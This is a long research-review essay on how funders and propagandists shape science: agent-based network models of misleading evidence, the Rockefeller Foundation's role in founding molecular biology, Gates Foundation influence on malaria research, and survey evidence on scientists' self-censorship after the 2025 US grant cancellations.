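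Suppose, for example, that 20 scientists each try the 60 per cent treatment on ten patients a round. Updating by Bayes' rule depends on the number of cures minus the number of failures, which averages +2 per scientist. The propagandist passes on the misleading trials among the 20, which add up to about −9.4 per round on average. A policy maker who also hears from four scientists gets +8 from them, which is too little to offset the propagandist, and drifts towards the wrong answer. One who hears from five gets +10 and drifts towards the right answer.

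This counts some results twice, because a policy maker may hear of the same trial from both a scientist and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues' main model also counts repeats, because repetition makes evidence more persuasive. If policy makers could spot the repeats, hearing from four scientists would be just enough.

Larger studies are a strong defence against the propagandist. If four scientists had treated the same 200 patients in trials of 50 each, the misleading trials would add up to less than −1 per round, and hearing from a single scientist would add +10. Weatherall and colleagues therefore recommend that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones. Adding scientists who each run small trials can make things worse, because it gives the propagandist more material while policy makers still listen to only a few people.

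Slow agreement also has a drawback that Zollman's model leaves out. When the propagandist is winning, a long scientific debate gives them more misleading results to share. A sparse network may then help the scientists find the truth but leave the public further from it.

The propagandist could instead pay for new studies, make them as small as possible, and publish only the favourable ones. With money for 1,000 patients, a propagandist could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and report only the failures. But Weatherall and colleagues think that sharing other people's results is cheaper, harder to detect and often more effective. Journalists can have a milder effect without meaning to mislead. When simulated journalists reported one result for each side in every round, policy makers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly.

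Freeborn and O'Connor (2024), in *Industrial Distraction*, describe how companies also fund and share accurate, often high-quality research that misleads people about what causes what. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work helped the industry by drawing attention to a cause other than cigarettes.

### More realistic researchers

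Schöppl (2025), in *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, objects that a choice between two treatments is too simple a picture of science, and models an exchange of arguments instead. In the model, thirty researchers look for separate pieces of evidence about a hypothesis and share them with their contacts. Some pieces are more informative than others. For example, knowing whether a patient smokes helps in judging whether she has lung cancer, but knowing that she recently travelled to Asia does not help by itself.

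Schöppl modelled a group in which a quarter of the researchers were under industry influence and nobody faked evidence. When the influenced researchers looked for the least informative evidence, the group became less accurate and more divided, because uninformative arguments crowded out useful ones. When they passed on only misleading evidence, the group's average error was roughly twice as large for much of the run. The model's design favours accurate beliefs, because there are only nine pieces of evidence to find and industry's researchers soon run out of misleading ones.

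What researchers tell one another may also matter. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, modelled a simplified version of an eighteenth-century dispute about burning. One theory held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston and should get lighter, while the other held that they take in oxygen and should get heavier. Half of the 16 simulated researchers could see changes in weight, and the rest could see only how much gas was taken up, which both theories in the model predicted equally well.

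When the researchers told one another only what each theory led them to expect, those who saw the gas favoured phlogiston and those who saw the weights favoured oxygen. When they also shared how confident they were in each theory, both halves came to favour oxygen. Members of a field may therefore need to hear which theory their colleagues believe as well as what those colleagues have measured. But here the researchers with the decisive evidence were right. If they had been confident and wrong, sharing their confidence would presumably have spread the mistake.

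Researchers may also doubt one another's evidence. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) changes Zollman's model so that researchers treat one another's results as uncertain. Weatherall and colleagues note that rules like this can seem reasonable and still leave a group permanently split.

### What can a simulation support?

A simulation is most useful against a claim that something cannot happen, because one coherent counterexample is enough to refute it. In Holman and Bruner's model, funding biases a field even though no researcher changes their views for money, which people sometimes argue cannot happen.

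Claims about how often something happens, or how much it matters, are much harder to support because the size of an effect depends on numbers the modeller chose. Rosenstock and colleagues say that network models provide "how-potentially" stories, which identify effects that might occur in real communities and are worth looking for. They would take an effect more seriously if it survived changes to the model, or if there were good reason to think a real field met the conditions for it. The benefit of sparse communication often does not survive changes to the model, but the benefit of a period of disagreement appears in all the models they discuss.

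Weatherall and colleagues claim more for their own model. They argue that, together with historical evidence, it gives strong reasons to think that the tobacco industry's promotion of favourable research helped delay action on smoking. Historians had already used the industry's documents to show that this promotion was deliberate, and the model shows how it could mislead even careful readers. The argument seems fair, although neither the documents nor the model can show how long the delay was.

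Some evidence comes from experiments with people. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Mason, Jones and Goldstone in which volunteers searched for high payoffs. Less connected groups seemed to do better when the search was difficult, which is consistent with Zollman's model. Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson also found some evidence for a similar effect in a 2015 experiment. Both experiments studied groups of volunteers working on set tasks, not scientific fields.

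The best real-world evidence on funders comes from drug trials. According to reviews cited by Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, industry-sponsored trials are significantly more likely to favour the sponsor's product, yet their methods are at least as good as those of independent trials. Holman and Bruner's model could produce this pattern, but so could companies that run sound trials and leave the disappointing ones unpublished. Drug Discovery News describes a study that found strong evidence of this practice, though it could not count every unpublished trial. Sponsorship is clearly associated with favourable results, but it is uncertain how much of this comes from funders selecting researchers.

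Testing Zollman's result on real science would be harder still, because it would require a measure of who communicated with whom in many fields with equally difficult questions whose answers later became known. In one run of the model in *Scientific Liquidity Agents* (2026), 26 pairs of researchers were in contact, but only two pairs wrote a paper together. Counting only co-authors would make that community look sparse despite its many contacts.

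A model's conclusions may not hold for real science, even when the model uses real data. *An Agent-based Model of Citation Behavior* (2025) bases its settings on the growth of a real speciality, the biology of exosomes (tiny packages that cells release), but limits its conclusions to the artificial world and offers them as questions about the real one.

Simulations have an advantage over studies of real fields because the modeller knows the right answer. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) can therefore compare each simulated scientist's influence with how well that scientist's theory performs. Investigators studying a real field usually have to rely on citations instead.

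## What happens when one philanthropist dominates a young field?

A dominant philanthropist can speed up a young field and influence who works in it, as the Rockefeller Foundation did for molecular biology in the 1930s. It is much harder to show that such a funder punishes dissent or narrows research. Letters from the period show that the Rockefeller Foundation asked one grantee to judge a rival grantee's work. Complaints about the Gates Foundation's role in malaria research rest mainly on testimony, which the foundation and some of its grantees dispute.

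### How Warren Weaver chose people

Before the Second World War, large private foundations were the main patrons of academic science in the United States. Government and industry spent more, but on research they carried out themselves, according to *The Management of Science* (Kohler, 1976). In the 1920s the Rockefeller boards mostly paid for buildings and endowments, partly because the trustees feared being accused of dictating to scientists. Raymond Fosdick, John D. Rockefeller's chief counsel, merged the boards in 1928 and gave the officers more say over research. In 1932 Warren Weaver, a mathematician from the University of Wisconsin, took charge of the natural sciences division.

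Weaver had no training in biology, but he thought it would advance fastest by borrowing from physics and chemistry. He paid for scientists to study living things with tools such as X-ray crystallography, which reveals the arrangement of atoms in a molecule, and the ultracentrifuge, which separates large molecules by spinning them. In 1938 he named this work "molecular biology".

At first he relied on outside committees to choose researchers, but as he grew more confident he looked for them himself. He and his staff sought out people whose work already crossed disciplines and persuaded them to take up biological problems, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. He favoured project grants of about $6,700 a year, usually for three years. By the end of 1934 he had selected 39 projects, which would have cost about $260,000 a year at that rate.

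These grants also let Weaver influence the research. Weaver (1944) sent the chemist Linus Pauling, at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), comments on a possible scheme and suggested working it out by 1 November so that the trustees could consider it in December. He was therefore helping to shape the proposal as well as judging it.

Few of Weaver's biochemistry grants went to conventional biochemists, and Kohler found the discipline's older American leaders "conspicuously absent". A dominant patron can therefore bypass a field's existing gatekeepers. But Weaver's early grantees also included Niels Bohr, August Krogh and The Svedberg, who had all already won Nobel prizes.

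Kohler gives no figure for the foundation's share of the field's money. CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations* calls the foundation the "Main Event" in basic biology until the war. An exact share would be hard to define because nobody in 1933 thought of molecular biology as a field, so the share would depend on how much biochemistry and genetics one counted.

### From three friends to a discipline

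The phage group studied bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria. Its leader, the German physicist Max Delbrück, had come to Caltech on a Rockefeller fellowship. When the war kept him from returning to Berlin, he took a junior post in physics at Vanderbilt University. The Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary on condition that he had half his time free for biology, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993).

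At the end of 1940 Delbrück met Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee who shared his interest in using phages to understand heredity. In 1943 they showed that bacteria become resistant to phages through mutation, which helped found bacterial genetics. That year Delbrück invited the microbiologist Alfred Hershey to Nashville, and the three formed the core of the group.

Most phage researchers then used strains they had isolated themselves, so they could not easily compare results. In 1944 Delbrück negotiated a "phage treaty" to concentrate their work on seven phages that all infect the same strain of bacteria. The next year he started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory near New York. About 130 people took the first ten courses, and at least 30 of them became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists, according to *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*. Eight people attended the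 group's first meeting in 1947, and hundreds attended later ones.

Mullins (1972) traced this growth in *The development of a scientific specialty* and later developed a general account of how specialities form. As Harvey summarises it, a loose group passes through four stages to become a speciality, and its members' students become successful in their own right and disperse. Most groups fail, and success depends on having a research programme. The phage group is famous for having succeeded, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens when a foundation supports a few friends.

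The foundation's early contribution was useful, but the group had other supporters. Luria held a Guggenheim fellowship, Cold Spring Harbor's director made the course possible, and Hershey later joined the Carnegie Institution. Delbrück said in an interview quoted in *Phage Takes* that "the first principle had to be openness." He wanted members to tell one another what they were doing without caring who got the credit.

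### Did the foundation steer biology?

Admirers give the Rockefeller Foundation most of the credit for establishing molecular biology. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* says that it rooted the field "almost singlehandedly". *A report on scientific branch creation* repeats a count in which 15 of 18 Nobel prizes in molecular biology between 1954 and 1965 went to people with Rockefeller support. But the count doesn't show how much of this success came from the money and how much from Weaver's skill at picking talented scientists. There were so few other patrons that many able people in the area would have held a Rockefeller grant whether or not it changed their work.

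Historians disagree about how far the foundation steered the science. Kohler describes Weaver as a manager who changed the direction of biochemistry but did not invent the idea behind his programme, since geneticists and embryologists were already promoting chemical approaches when he arrived. Kay, in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), argues that leading scientists and their sponsors directed biology together, towards a shared vision, which would mean that neither group led the other.

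Pnina Abir-Am thinks others have exaggerated the Rockefeller Foundation's role. According to García Deister (2011, *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*), she accepts that the foundation sped up the use of molecular methods in the life sciences, but not that it directly brought about molecular biology. Four critics disputed her reappraisal. One of them, Robert Olby, later pointed out that Weaver was the first to call a broad research programme "molecular biology" (Olby 1990, *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*). That does not settle who created the field, because a funder can name something scientists are already doing.

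The dispute is partly about what "molecular biology" means. If it means applying physics and chemistry to living matter, the foundation was central from the start. If it means the work on genes that followed the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953, other patrons were funding the field by then.

Weaver had every reason to overstate what his support achieved, but his own assessment seems about right. In a 1936 progress report, he admitted that much of it had added to the quantity of research without changing its nature, but said that some lines of work would not have existed without it.

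### The Gates Foundation and malaria

The Gates Foundation spent about $1.2 billion on malaria research between 2000 and early 2008, according to the *New York Times* article *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil, 2008). In the late 1990s, all funders together had spent as little as $84 million a year, and drug companies had largely abandoned the disease. The foundation's spending averaged about $150 million a year, which would have been 64 per cent of the total if everyone else had continued to spend $84 million. Its true share was probably lower, since $84 million was a low point and other funders may have increased their spending.

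In a memo to the director general of the World Health Organization (WHO) in late 2007, Arata Kochi, the head of its malaria programme, called the Gates Foundation's money crucial but warned of its unintended consequences. He wrote that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'", with their research funding linked to that of others in the group. Because each had an interest in protecting the others' work, he argued, it was becoming harder to get independent reviews of research proposals. He also complained that the foundation wanted its favoured research to guide the WHO's recommendations.

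The memo became public in February 2008. Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, replied that the foundation did not hold scientists captive and encouraged "a lot of external review". A WHO spokeswoman said the memo gave one department's view. Amir Attaran, a health policy expert at the University of Ottawa, thought Kochi was "dead right" and said the Gates-funded policy groups he knew suffered from groupthink.

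### Did dissenters suffer?

Some of the Rockefeller Foundation's advisers openly opposed Weaver's programme. In 1934 a committee under Fosdick asked outside scientists to assess it. Their chairman was Simon Flexner, director of the Rockefeller Institute, a medical research centre. Flexner warned that the programme would tempt scientists to choose subjects for the sake of grants, and that the officers might have imposed their ideas on laboratories. He also thought it odd that mathematicians and physicists should dominate research in biology. Fosdick wrote privately that he had got "very little" from the scientists' reports, and the programme continued.

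Fosdick ignored Flexner but does not seem to have punished him. However, Flexner had his own institute and did not need Weaver's grants. The other two critics Kohler quotes probably did not need them either, since Henry Dakin ran a private laboratory and William Howell was an emeritus professor. We can infer little from their frankness about what a young chemist who hoped for a project grant would have dared to say.

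Kochi's main example of pressure concerned IPTi, a treatment in which babies received an old malaria drug, Fansidar, at three of their vaccination visits. In early studies it reduced malaria cases by about 25 per cent. But each dose protected a baby for only a month, resistance to the drug was growing, and the drug could cause rare but deadly reactions. WHO scientists had doubts about the treatment, and Kochi wrote that the foundation and the scientists it backed met the WHO's objections with "intense and aggressive opposition".

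A foundation can argue hard for a treatment without punishing people who doubt it. In 2010 the WHO itself recommended IPTi for areas with moderate to high malaria transmission and limited resistance to the drug. The WHO may have given in to pressure, or the foundation's scientists may have been right.

Attaran made a more direct charge. He said scientists were afraid of the foundation's malaria chief, Regina Rabinovich, whom he called "autocratic". Yamada said this was inaccurate. In McNeil's article, neither Attaran nor Kochi named anyone who had lost a grant for disagreeing. Global Health Watch's *The Gates Foundation* draws on interviews with 21 global health experts, all of whom asked for anonymity or preferred to speak off the record. Several asked the interviewers not to describe specific incidents. They may have feared the foundation or just been cautious, but either way nobody else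 can check what they said.

According to McNeil, Kochi had lost an earlier job running the WHO's tuberculosis work, partly because he had offended donors such as the Rockefeller Foundation. This is the closest thing to a documented penalty, but it involved a different disease and different donors, and McNeil describes Kochi as openly undiplomatic.

Kochi was also not always careful with his claims. Earlier in February 2008 he had announced that child deaths had fallen by 50 to 60 per cent in Zambia, Ethiopia and Rwanda. The WHO never finalised the report behind those figures, according to a post quoted in GiveWell's *Aid Watch on questionable claims of success against malaria*.

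### Could reviewers be independent?

The Rockefeller case has the clearest evidence of a conflict of interest. Dorothy Wrinch, a mathematician, proposed that an unusual chemical link, the cyclol bond, held proteins together. She had a five-year Rockefeller fellowship from 1935, according to Agnes Scott College's biography. In February 1937, Weaver (1937) asked Pauling, another Rockefeller grantee, what he thought of her recent work.

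In a single letter a year later, Pauling thanked Weaver for his support, said that a presentation by Wrinch had disappointed him, and asked about offering a colleague a temporary post (*Letter from Linus Pauling to Warren Weaver. February 23, 1938*). In March he gave Weaver a four-page *Report on the work of Dr. Dorothy Wrinch* (1938). By October 1939 Pauling and Wrinch were openly disputing a paper he had published on protein structure. He told Weaver that her rebuttal had not yet appeared, but credited her with drawing attention to the problem (*Letter from Linus Pauling to Warren Weaver. October 20, 1939*).

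Weaver had good reason to ask Pauling, since few people understood the subject as well. Pauling was also right that the cyclol bond does not hold proteins together. But he was judging a rival for a funder whose support he needed, and he would have had the same incentive to criticise her if she had been right. The letters do not show whether his opinion cost her any money.

Part of the problem Kochi described follows from arithmetic and does not require a conspiracy. If 60 per cent of the experts who could review a malaria proposal have grants from one foundation, a panel of three chosen at random has a 0.4³, or 6 per cent, chance of including no grantees. If 30 per cent have grants, the chance is 34 per cent. A funder can look for reviewers it does not support, but in a small field it will soon run short of them.

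David McCoy and colleagues later concluded in *The Lancet* that the foundation awarded grants through personal networks, without independent or technical peer review. Recipients of major malaria grants replied in *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation* that this had "certainly not been our experience". They said their good relationships with the foundation's project officers did not make its reviews less rigorous.

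The grantees declared their interest and could describe the reviews they had been through. Their descriptions are good evidence that reviews took place, but do not address Kochi's doubts about the reviewers' independence. Global Health Watch notes that the foundation had outside advisory committees, but nobody had critically examined how free their members were from its patronage.

### Did the range of research narrow?

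Fosdick expected scientists to take up whatever foundations would fund. If a foundation announced an interest in astronomy, he wrote in 1934, plenty of institutions would "develop a zeal" for it. A funder can also shift a field without changing anyone's mind, by supporting people who already share its views, as in Holman and Bruner's model.

Weaver's foundation narrowed its own spending, but this narrowed science only where nobody else funded the work it left out. The foundation stopped supporting the earth sciences, reduced general fellowships and abolished grants that universities could spend as they liked. Within biology, Weaver gave little to experimental embryology because he thought the field needed no special help. He left most research on nutrition to government and drug companies, which already paid for it.

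Molecular biology soon had several centres and patrons. After the war, groups in Cambridge, Paris, Geneva and Brussels developed their own methods (Rheinberger, 2012, *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*), and European governments took an interest from about 1960. The foundation's dominance lasted less than twenty years. By 1951, when Weaver proposed moving on to other work, federal money had replaced the foundation's as the field's main support in the United States.

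In malaria research, the main change was in the goal. Melinda Gates declared in 2007 that "any goal short of eradicating malaria is accepting malaria". Global health experts had been cautious about making eradication the goal, but it now shapes every aspect of malaria work, according to Devex's *Gates Foundation shapes investments to 'accelerate to zero' on malaria*. In 2008 hardly any experts expected malaria to disappear within a few decades, and Kochi thought donors would do more good by spending the money on mosquito nets (The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn*, 2008).

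People who share a goal can still pursue it in different ways. The Gates Foundation's malaria *Strategy Overview* (2011) includes vaccines, drugs and diagnostics, as well as better delivery of existing tools. But the goal of eradication affects which tools look worth developing. A vaccine that prevents severe illness without stopping transmission would save many lives but do little to eradicate the disease.

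Research can also narrow without anyone losing money. Suppose funders divide $84 million equally among ten approaches, and a newcomer adds $150 million for three of them. The other seven still get $59 million between them, but their share of the total falls from 70 to 25 per cent. Their supporters may feel pushed out, even though the newcomer took nothing from them. If young scientists then choose the better-funded approaches, the other seven may actually shrink.

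### The missing comparison

The effect of a dominant patron is the difference between what happened to a field and what would have happened under other funders, which nobody can observe. A near-threshold comparison needs many applicants on either side of a funding line, but only a few fields have ever had a dominant patron, too few to compare in this way.

The closest thing to an experiment is the accident that brought Weaver to the Rockefeller Foundation. His predecessor, the plant physiologist Herman Spoehr, wanted to support the basic science behind agriculture and forestry, and the money might have gone to plant science if he had not resigned in August 1931. But comparing the later progress of plant science and molecular biology would not isolate the effect of the money, because Weaver chose areas where new techniques were likely to produce striking results soon.

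Studying what happened when the foundation left doesn't help much either, because government money was arriving at the same time. In malaria, spending was so low in the late 1990s that almost any large new funder would have transformed the field. The fair comparison is therefore with what the same money would have done if it had come from several independent sources, not with the field in the 1990s.

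It is easier to study whether critics fare worse than other applicants. A dominant funder could open its records of rejected proposals to outside researchers, as the *Journal of Human Resources* did with its submissions. The researchers could then compare critics of the funder's approach with equally qualified applicants who had not criticised it. This comparison would still miss people who kept quiet or never applied. Access to records also affects which conflicts become known. Historians can see how Weaver consulted Pauling about Wrinch because archives kept their letters and made them public. A funder whose correspondence stays private may therefore look better than the Rockefeller Foundation even if it behaved no better.

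## How often do scientists censor themselves, and does dependence on funders explain it?

In American surveys from 2025 and 2026, between a fifth and just over half of researchers said they had changed or held back something in their research for political reasons. The share depends partly on whether the question is about wording a proposal or choosing a topic. Researchers name public harassment more often than damage to their careers as a reason for keeping quiet. Some funders press researchers to delay or soften results, but no study seems to have tested whether scientists who depend more on a single funder censor themselves more.

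Self-censorship means withholding or softening a question, finding or opinion for fear of the consequences. A study that nobody proposed leaves no record, so researchers have mostly had to ask scientists what they have held back.

### The scientists on the list

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. His amendment failed by two votes. That October Republicans asked the NIH's director to justify ten grants. A committee staffer then mistakenly sent his office a different list, of more than 250 grants, mostly for research on sex, drug use and HIV. A conservative lobbying group later said it had compiled that list. The NIH reviewed the grants, defended them all and cancelled none.

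Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied how the controversy had affected the 162 researchers involved. She interviewed 30 of them and then sent all of them a survey in 2006, which 82 (51 per cent) completed. Of these respondents, 51 per cent said they had removed "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of later NIH proposals. Seventeen per cent had dropped studies or not renewed them, and 7 per cent had reframed studies to look less sensitive. One researcher, for example, stopped studying single people with minority sexual preferences and studied married heterosexual couples instead. Four changed jobs, and one of them left academic research.

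Kempner gives no figure for those who changed nothing, but her percentages imply that it was between 25 and 49 per cent. It would be 49 per cent if everyone who dropped or reframed a study also removed words, and 25 per cent if nobody did both.

Removing a word is weak evidence of fear because it takes so little effort. A researcher who sees a 3 per cent chance of losing a $1 million grant faces an expected loss of $30,000, which is reason enough to edit an abstract. Dropping a study is a real sacrifice, so the 17 per cent is stronger evidence of fear.

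The researchers mainly feared politicians who could act through the NIH, not the NIH itself. The agency had stood by them, and its project officers often advised them on which words to remove. But dependence on the NIH probably influenced how they responded. All but eight had already applied to it again, and in interviews they explained that only federal grants could pay for large projects. Researchers with other options might have looked for another funder instead of changing their topic.

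Kempner had no comparison group of researchers not on the list, and her participants were recalling events two or three years old. She accepts that her study cannot show that the controversy caused the changes.

### Taboos among psychologists

*Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from late 2021. Of the 4,603 professors invited, 470 (10 per cent) answered at least part of it. The survey covered ten contested statements, for instance that men and women differ psychologically because of evolution. Professors rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that each statement was true or false. They then imagined the topic coming up at a conference or similar event and answered the question "how reluctant would you feel about sharing your beliefs on this topic openly?"

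Average reluctance ranged from 26 to 50, depending on the statement. These averages do not measure the share of professors who censor themselves, because a few very reluctant people can produce the same average as many slightly reluctant ones. Tenured and untenured professors were equally reluctant. Tenure makes professors hard to fire, but colleagues can still shun them.

For nine of the ten statements, professors who thought the statement was true were more reluctant to speak than those who doubted it. Someone listening at a conference would therefore hear too much from the doubters and could mistake their view for a consensus. The exception was the statement that academia discriminates against Black people, which made doubters more reluctant to speak.

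The fear may be reasonable even though most of the professors opposed punishing colleagues for their conclusions, because a few people are enough to make trouble. If 5 per cent of academics would attack someone over an opinion, an audience of 50 academics has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

### Censorship with good intentions

*Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) argues that censorship often comes from scientists themselves, who mainly want to protect their own reputations, their colleagues or vulnerable groups. A head of department who warns a junior researcher that a topic could ruin her career may want to help her.

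Part of the evidence comes from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group that keeps a database of scholars who have faced calls for punishment. In 64 cases academics had targeted a colleague's scholarship, and nearly all of these cases involved worries about harm. But those were the critics' stated reasons, and people tend to give reasons that reflect well on them. The argument is more convincing for friendly advice, such as the advice NIH project officers gave Kempner's researchers. Such advice can keep a subject out of a field even if nobody intends to suppress it.

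### When funders want different results

Pressure from a funder is easier to study because the researcher can report something that another person did. McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021), in *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, contacted the authors of 208 published trials of ways to improve diet, exercise or sexual health, or to reduce smoking, drinking and drug use. Authors of 104 trials replied. They answered seven questions about the funder's behaviour, such as whether it had

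- been reluctant to publish findings it viewed as unfavourable;
- delayed reporting until a better moment, such as after an election;
- asked for changes to the conclusions;
- tried to discredit members of the research team.

The possible answers were "not at all", "a little" and "substantially", and McCrabb and colleagues counted either of the last two as suppression. Of the 98 who answered, 18 per cent reported at least one such event. The most common was reluctance to publish, at 9 per cent. The researchers did not ask what form the reluctance took, so it could have been anything from a disappointed email to a veto. On the other hand, they found their respondents through published papers, so they missed any trial that a funder had kept from being published at all.

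Government bodies whose main work is not research, such as health departments and local councils, had the highest rate, at 28 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for dedicated research agencies. This may be because a department that runs a programme has more to lose from a study showing that the programme fails, but a gap this size could also be due to chance.

Nobody reported pressure from a philanthropic or industry funder. This is very weak evidence that such funders behave better, because the published percentages imply that only about six of the trials had purely philanthropic or industry money. Even if the true rate of such reports were 18 per cent, six trials would produce none about 30 per cent of the time.

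Employers with a stake in the results also seem to interfere more. McCrabb and colleagues describe an Australian survey of ecologists and conservation scientists in which 34 per cent of those in government and 30 per cent of those in industry reported suppression, compared with 5 per cent of those at universities. In government and industry, the suppression mostly affected internal communication and dealings with the media. In a 2015 survey of Canadian federal scientists, 24 per cent said that someone had asked them to leave findings out of reports.

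These surveys count attempts to influence researchers, not self-censorship. They include researchers who refused a funder's request but miss those who guessed what the funder wanted and complied before being asked.

### After the grant cancellations of 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled research grants on an unprecedented scale. The NIH and NSF cancelled or suspended 7,840 grants, though courts later reversed some of these decisions, according to Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*. Several groups have since surveyed American researchers. Bright Line Watch, which monitors American democracy, asked political scientists about academic freedom in *Threats to democracy and academic freedom after Trump's second first 100 days* (2025). The American Society of Naturalists' *2025 July Survey* and *2026 July Survey* covered ecology, evolution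 and marine science. SciOPS, a survey panel at Arizona State University, reached 280 scientists in fields from biology to computer science.

| Survey | Replies | What researchers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Bright Line Watch, April 2025 | 760 | 20% hold back in research, 55% in public comment |
| American Society of Naturalists, 2025 | 1,392 | 48% felt a chilling effect on free speech |
| Ithaka S+R, autumn 2025 | 4,003 | 20% avoided topics because of state law or policy |
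| SciOPS | 280 | 55% edited keywords in proposals |
| American Society of Naturalists, 2026 | 977 | 51% felt a chilling effect on free speech |

The Conversation's *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* reports on the SciOPS survey of what scientists had done since January 2025 out of concern for their work or career. More than a third had abandoned plans for at least one research topic, and 43 per cent had warned students or collaborators to be careful about what they said publicly. The share who edited keywords is close to Kempner's 51 per cent, even though her researchers had been on a list of targets and SciOPS surveyed a broad sample. The share who abandoned topics is about twice hers, although the questions differed.

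Some of the rewording had little to do with the content of the research. One ecologist told the American Society of Naturalists about advice to remove the word "diverse" from a proposal on biodiversity. Government scientists described more direct restrictions. One agricultural research agency gave its staff a list of about 167 words and phrases to avoid, including "climate" and "runoff". Following such an order is not self-censorship, but scientists asked about a "chilling effect" can report both.

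In its survey, Ithaka S+R asked more precisely whether researchers had "avoided pursuing certain topics" in the past five years because of changes in state law or policy. In states that restrict teaching on subjects such as race and gender, 29 per cent said they had. Researchers in education and nursing were more likely than social scientists to say so, and mathematicians were less likely. This suggests that respondents were describing real exposure to the laws, not just general unhappiness with politics.

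### Whom do scientists fear?

Two of the surveys asked what researchers thought might happen to them. The psychologists rated each risk from 0 to 100, while the political scientists who censored themselves ticked the concerns that applied, so only the order within each column is meaningful.

| Feared consequence | Psychologists, 2021 (average rating) | Political scientists, 2025 (share naming it) |
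|---|---|---|
| Harassment or attacks on social media | 64 | 64% |
| Ostracism or social exclusion | 55 | 16% |
| Damage to career | 45 | 48% |
| Violence | 27 | 19% |
| Prosecution or fines | not asked | 26% |

Public attacks rank first in both columns, but fear of colleagues ranks high among the psychologists and low among the political scientists. One likely reason is that Clark and colleagues asked about opinions that other psychologists consider taboo, whereas Bright Line Watch asked about self-censorship three months into a new administration. Of the political scientists who held back, 71 per cent blamed politics beyond their campus, and fewer than a tenth blamed only their own. Scientists' fears therefore seem to depend on who is threatening them at the time.

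Another survey, by AAC&U (2024), an association of American colleges and universities, found that about as many academics had felt political pressure from their employers as from their colleagues. Twenty-five per cent had felt pressure to conform to administrators' political views and 24 per cent to those of the faculty as a whole.

Funders hardly appear in these results because respondents were hardly asked about them. The political scientists could not choose loss of funding as an answer, and the psychologists saw grants mentioned only as an example of career damage. The surveys therefore support ranking harassment above career damage, but they can't show where fear of funders would rank.

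### Fear and actual penalties

Researchers used to fear penalties much more often than they faced them. No one in Kempner's study lost a grant, yet 54 per cent reported feeling nervous, fearful or paranoid about the political environment. Clark and colleagues' review cites a national survey of American academics in which 34 per cent said peers had pressed them to avoid controversial research, while 4 to 11 per cent had been disciplined or threatened with discipline for their teaching or research.

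The gap has narrowed since 2025. In the Ithaka S+R survey, 8 per cent of researchers had lost a federal grant that year. Nearly a fifth of physical scientists have lost federal funding since early 2025 (McKenzie 2026, *Funding Cuts, Public Trust, and AI Dominate Concerns for Physical Scientists*). Many of them may have lost it because of general budget cuts rather than anything they said.

Penalties can also be severe when they come. FIRE surveyed 209 scholars who had faced calls for punishment over their speech between 2020 and 2024, and 94 per cent reported harm, which for many included lost jobs or damaged reputations. The survey didn't measure how likely an outspoken scholar is to become a target. There may be few penalties because most people who expected one kept quiet, so a low number doesn't prove that people worry too much. Similarly, outsiders in the life sciences stayed away from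 eminent scientists' subfields even though nobody visibly blocked them.

### How much can self-reports show?

Low response is the most obvious weakness. McCrabb and colleagues calculated that their result would be 9 per cent if none of the authors who failed to reply had experienced suppression, and 59 per cent if all of them had. Only about 3 per cent of the people Ithaka S+R contacted responded, so the same calculation turns its 20 per cent into a range from 0.6 to 98 per cent. Neither extreme is believable, but the large number of replies does not narrow the range.

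The direction of the error is also unclear, because angry people may be keener to answer and frightened people may refuse. Eight researchers were enthusiastic about Kempner's study, while three declined because they feared somebody might subpoena the data.

People who do answer may misjudge their own motives. A scientist who dropped a failing project may prefer to blame politics. Another who has spent years learning what a funder likes may no longer notice any pressure. These surveys also mostly miss people who gave up on research early.

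### Does dependence matter?

The closest evidence comes from *Delay and Secrecy* (Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole, 2011), a study of academics in Germany with outside sponsors. A 10 per cent increase in the share of a researcher's sponsorship that came from industry raised the chance of delayed publication or secrecy by 4.4 percentage points. The later journal version allows for the possibility that certain kinds of researcher seek out sponsors.

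This is evidence that a higher share of industry funding goes with less openness, but it does not measure dependence on one funder. A researcher with ten corporate sponsors has a high share of industry funding but could manage without any one of them. Delay and secrecy may also come from a contract the researcher signed willingly, rather than from fear.

Dependence on funders could still explain self-censorship even though tenured psychologists were found to be no bolder than untenured ones. Tenure protects a professor's salary from an employer, but the professor may still need one funder to keep a laboratory open. In a survey by the American Society of Naturalists, federal grants covered an average of 15 per cent of salary for tenured academics and between 63 and 75 per cent for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The society's report does not compare these shares with the chilling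 effect. That comparison would be an easy first test, though junior researchers have other reasons to be cautious.

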